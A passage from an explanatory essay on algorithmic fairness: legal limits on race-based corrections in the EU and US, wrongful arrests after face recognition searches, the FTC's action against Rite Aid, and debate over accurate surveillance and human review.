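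These safeguards protect people from the misuse of a list of their ethnic origins, which could do far more harm than a biased shop camera. They also make bias harder to find. An outside auditor counts as another party, so a company may struggle to let one check its figures. If a hospital deletes its patients' ethnic data after a correction and its population later changes, it may have no data to repeat the test. The law does not rule out collecting the data again, but the hospital would have to justify it again.

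### When may an American employer correct for race or sex?

American law puts more of its limits on the correction itself. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has banned employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters with a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the reverse. It would be illegal to weight the two parts differently for each group, even though this could improve the predictions for everyone.

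An employer that applied separate thresholds to test scores would break the same rule. Courts have made an exception for physical fitness, and in one case allowed a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women. When Bent wrote, it was unclear whether a machine-learning model counts as an employment test and whether developers may use race during training to make the model's results more equal.

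Group-based adjustment has sometimes hurt the groups that fairness methods aim to help. Starr (2023) describes the National Football League's settlement with more than 20,000 former players over concussions. The scheme assessed impairment by comparing each player's cognitive test scores with the normal range for his race. Because the average for Black players was lower, a score that qualified a white player for a payment could count as normal for a Black player. The league announced in 2021 that it would end the practice.

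Other parts of American law give employers a reason to look for unequal results. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify it as a business necessity. The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then planned to close almost all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from its main rule on credit discrimination, effective July 2026.

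In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and declared the Commission's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It argued that they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. An employer would now need to show only that a practice is reasonable or useful. The person suing would then have to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

The opinion does not change the law that courts apply. Crowell & Moring point out that Title VII and earlier rulings still recognise disparate impact, so rejected applicants can still sue over a racial gap that an employer ignores. If the employer uses race to correct the gap, other applicants may sue over the correction. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts accept certain fairness techniques as a lawful way to avoid both kinds of lawsuit.

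States have met the same resistance. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI to overturn it. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one on transparency and consumers' rights that is due to start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

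A better label is probably easier to defend in court than a separate threshold. The relabelled health models did not use race to calculate patients' scores, and the hospital could justify them as a way to find sick people. But the researchers needed data on race to discover the problem, and an employer that fears being accused of making decisions based on race may prefer not to measure its results.

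### What went wrong in the wrongful arrests?

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and a face recognition search using a poor still from its security camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police had then shown a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had seen the theft only on video.

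The software made a false match, but several other failures turned it into an arrest. The picture was too poor for a reliable search, and police treated the contractor's choice as independent confirmation, although it added almost no evidence. Face search finds people who resemble the person in the picture, so anyone who compares the picture with the result will probably see a resemblance too.

Better pictures do not solve the problem of wrongful arrests after face searches. In New Jersey in 2019, a thief left behind a fake driving licence, and a face search using its photograph led police to Nijeer Parks. He spent ten days in jail, although he had been about 30 miles away and later found a receipt to prove it. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search matched her and the victim identified her from an old photograph. She was eight months pregnant,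 but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 identified eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Seven were Black. Most would probably have avoided arrest if police had done basic checks, such as confirming an alibi or comparing tattoos. In one case, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as a man on a Miami bank's security video, but he had gone there to deposit a genuine cheque, and the police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent one.

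The high share of Black people among the eight fits NIST's finding that much of this software produces more false matches for Black faces. The share could also be high because police search for Black suspects more often, or because the databases they search hold more photographs of Black people. Eight known cases are not enough to separate these causes, and many more may be unreported. Equalising the software's error rates might have prevented some of the false matches, but it would not have made police check alibis.

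### Rite Aid's cameras

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

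According to the Commission's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. Many of the stored pictures were poor images from security cameras or employees' phones, and the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it. A single stored picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country, and it is very unlikely that these were all the same person.

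Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid's choice of where to install it made this worse. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a shop where white people were the largest group. If the software had been equally accurate for everyone, and each visit to a shop with the system had carried the same small risk of a false alert, the average customer in those other areas would still have faced about six times the risk.

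### Does equal accuracy make surveillance more acceptable?

Some critics object to making face recognition work better for Black people. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that the technology's main users would be police and security agencies that already treat Black people unjustly. On this view, better recognition of Black faces mostly makes Black people easier to track. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) similarly argue that making software better at predicting where crime will happen would leave many of the ethical problems of policing unsolved, and that a technical fix can hide the need for deeper change.

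Fixing the errors in face recognition can also remove a persuasive argument for restricting it. In June 2020, after audits such as Gender Shades and during protests against police racism, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. If both products had been equally accurate for everyone, their critics would have had to rely on objections to surveillance itself, and companies and governments find those objections easier to dismiss.

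The opposing argument is that accuracy matters to the people who face these systems now. A Black shopper in a pharmacy with cameras gains nothing from higher error rates while campaigners wait for a ban that may never come. Inaccuracy also protects people poorly from surveillance, because the false matches that make a system less useful to the police wrongly identify innocent people. And the technology has uses that most people welcome, such as unlocking a phone or passing quickly through a border gate, and groups for whom it works badly miss out on them.

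The two positions can be reconciled in principle. If a system is in use, its errors should not fall mainly on one group, but meeting that standard does not justify using it. The remaining disagreement is about what happens in practice. If companies correct a product and police then use it on far more people, the total number of false matches could rise even as the rate falls. For example, if the error rate fell to a fifth of its previous level but searches increased tenfold, the number of false matches would double. A regulator could limit this by deciding whether a use is acceptable before considering how accurate the software is.

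### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

In the hospital study, having doctors review the software's scores did little to raise the share of Black patients enrolled. Companies and police forces often defend their software by saying that it only makes suggestions and a person decides, but the effect of that human review is rarely measured. The doctors saw the scores alongside information from patients' records and decided whom to consider for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. The doctors closed only about a tenth of the gap between those two figures, and that small improvement could have been chance. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors may not have been entirely free to choose.

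Reviewers also see only what the software shows them. A doctor can reject a healthy patient with a high score, but has no reason to look up a sick patient whose score was too low for the list. In face search, an officer may reject a poor match but usually cannot recognise that the right person is missing from the results. British inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence.

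Review is more useful when it brings in information that did not come from the search, such as phone records, fingerprints or a witness who saw the crime. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest someone because of a face search alone, or because a witness picked the person from a set of photographs shown directly after a face search. Such rules are hard to enforce when the case file doesn't mention the search. A face search led Louisiana police to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana, but the warrant for his arrest attributed the identification to a "credible source".
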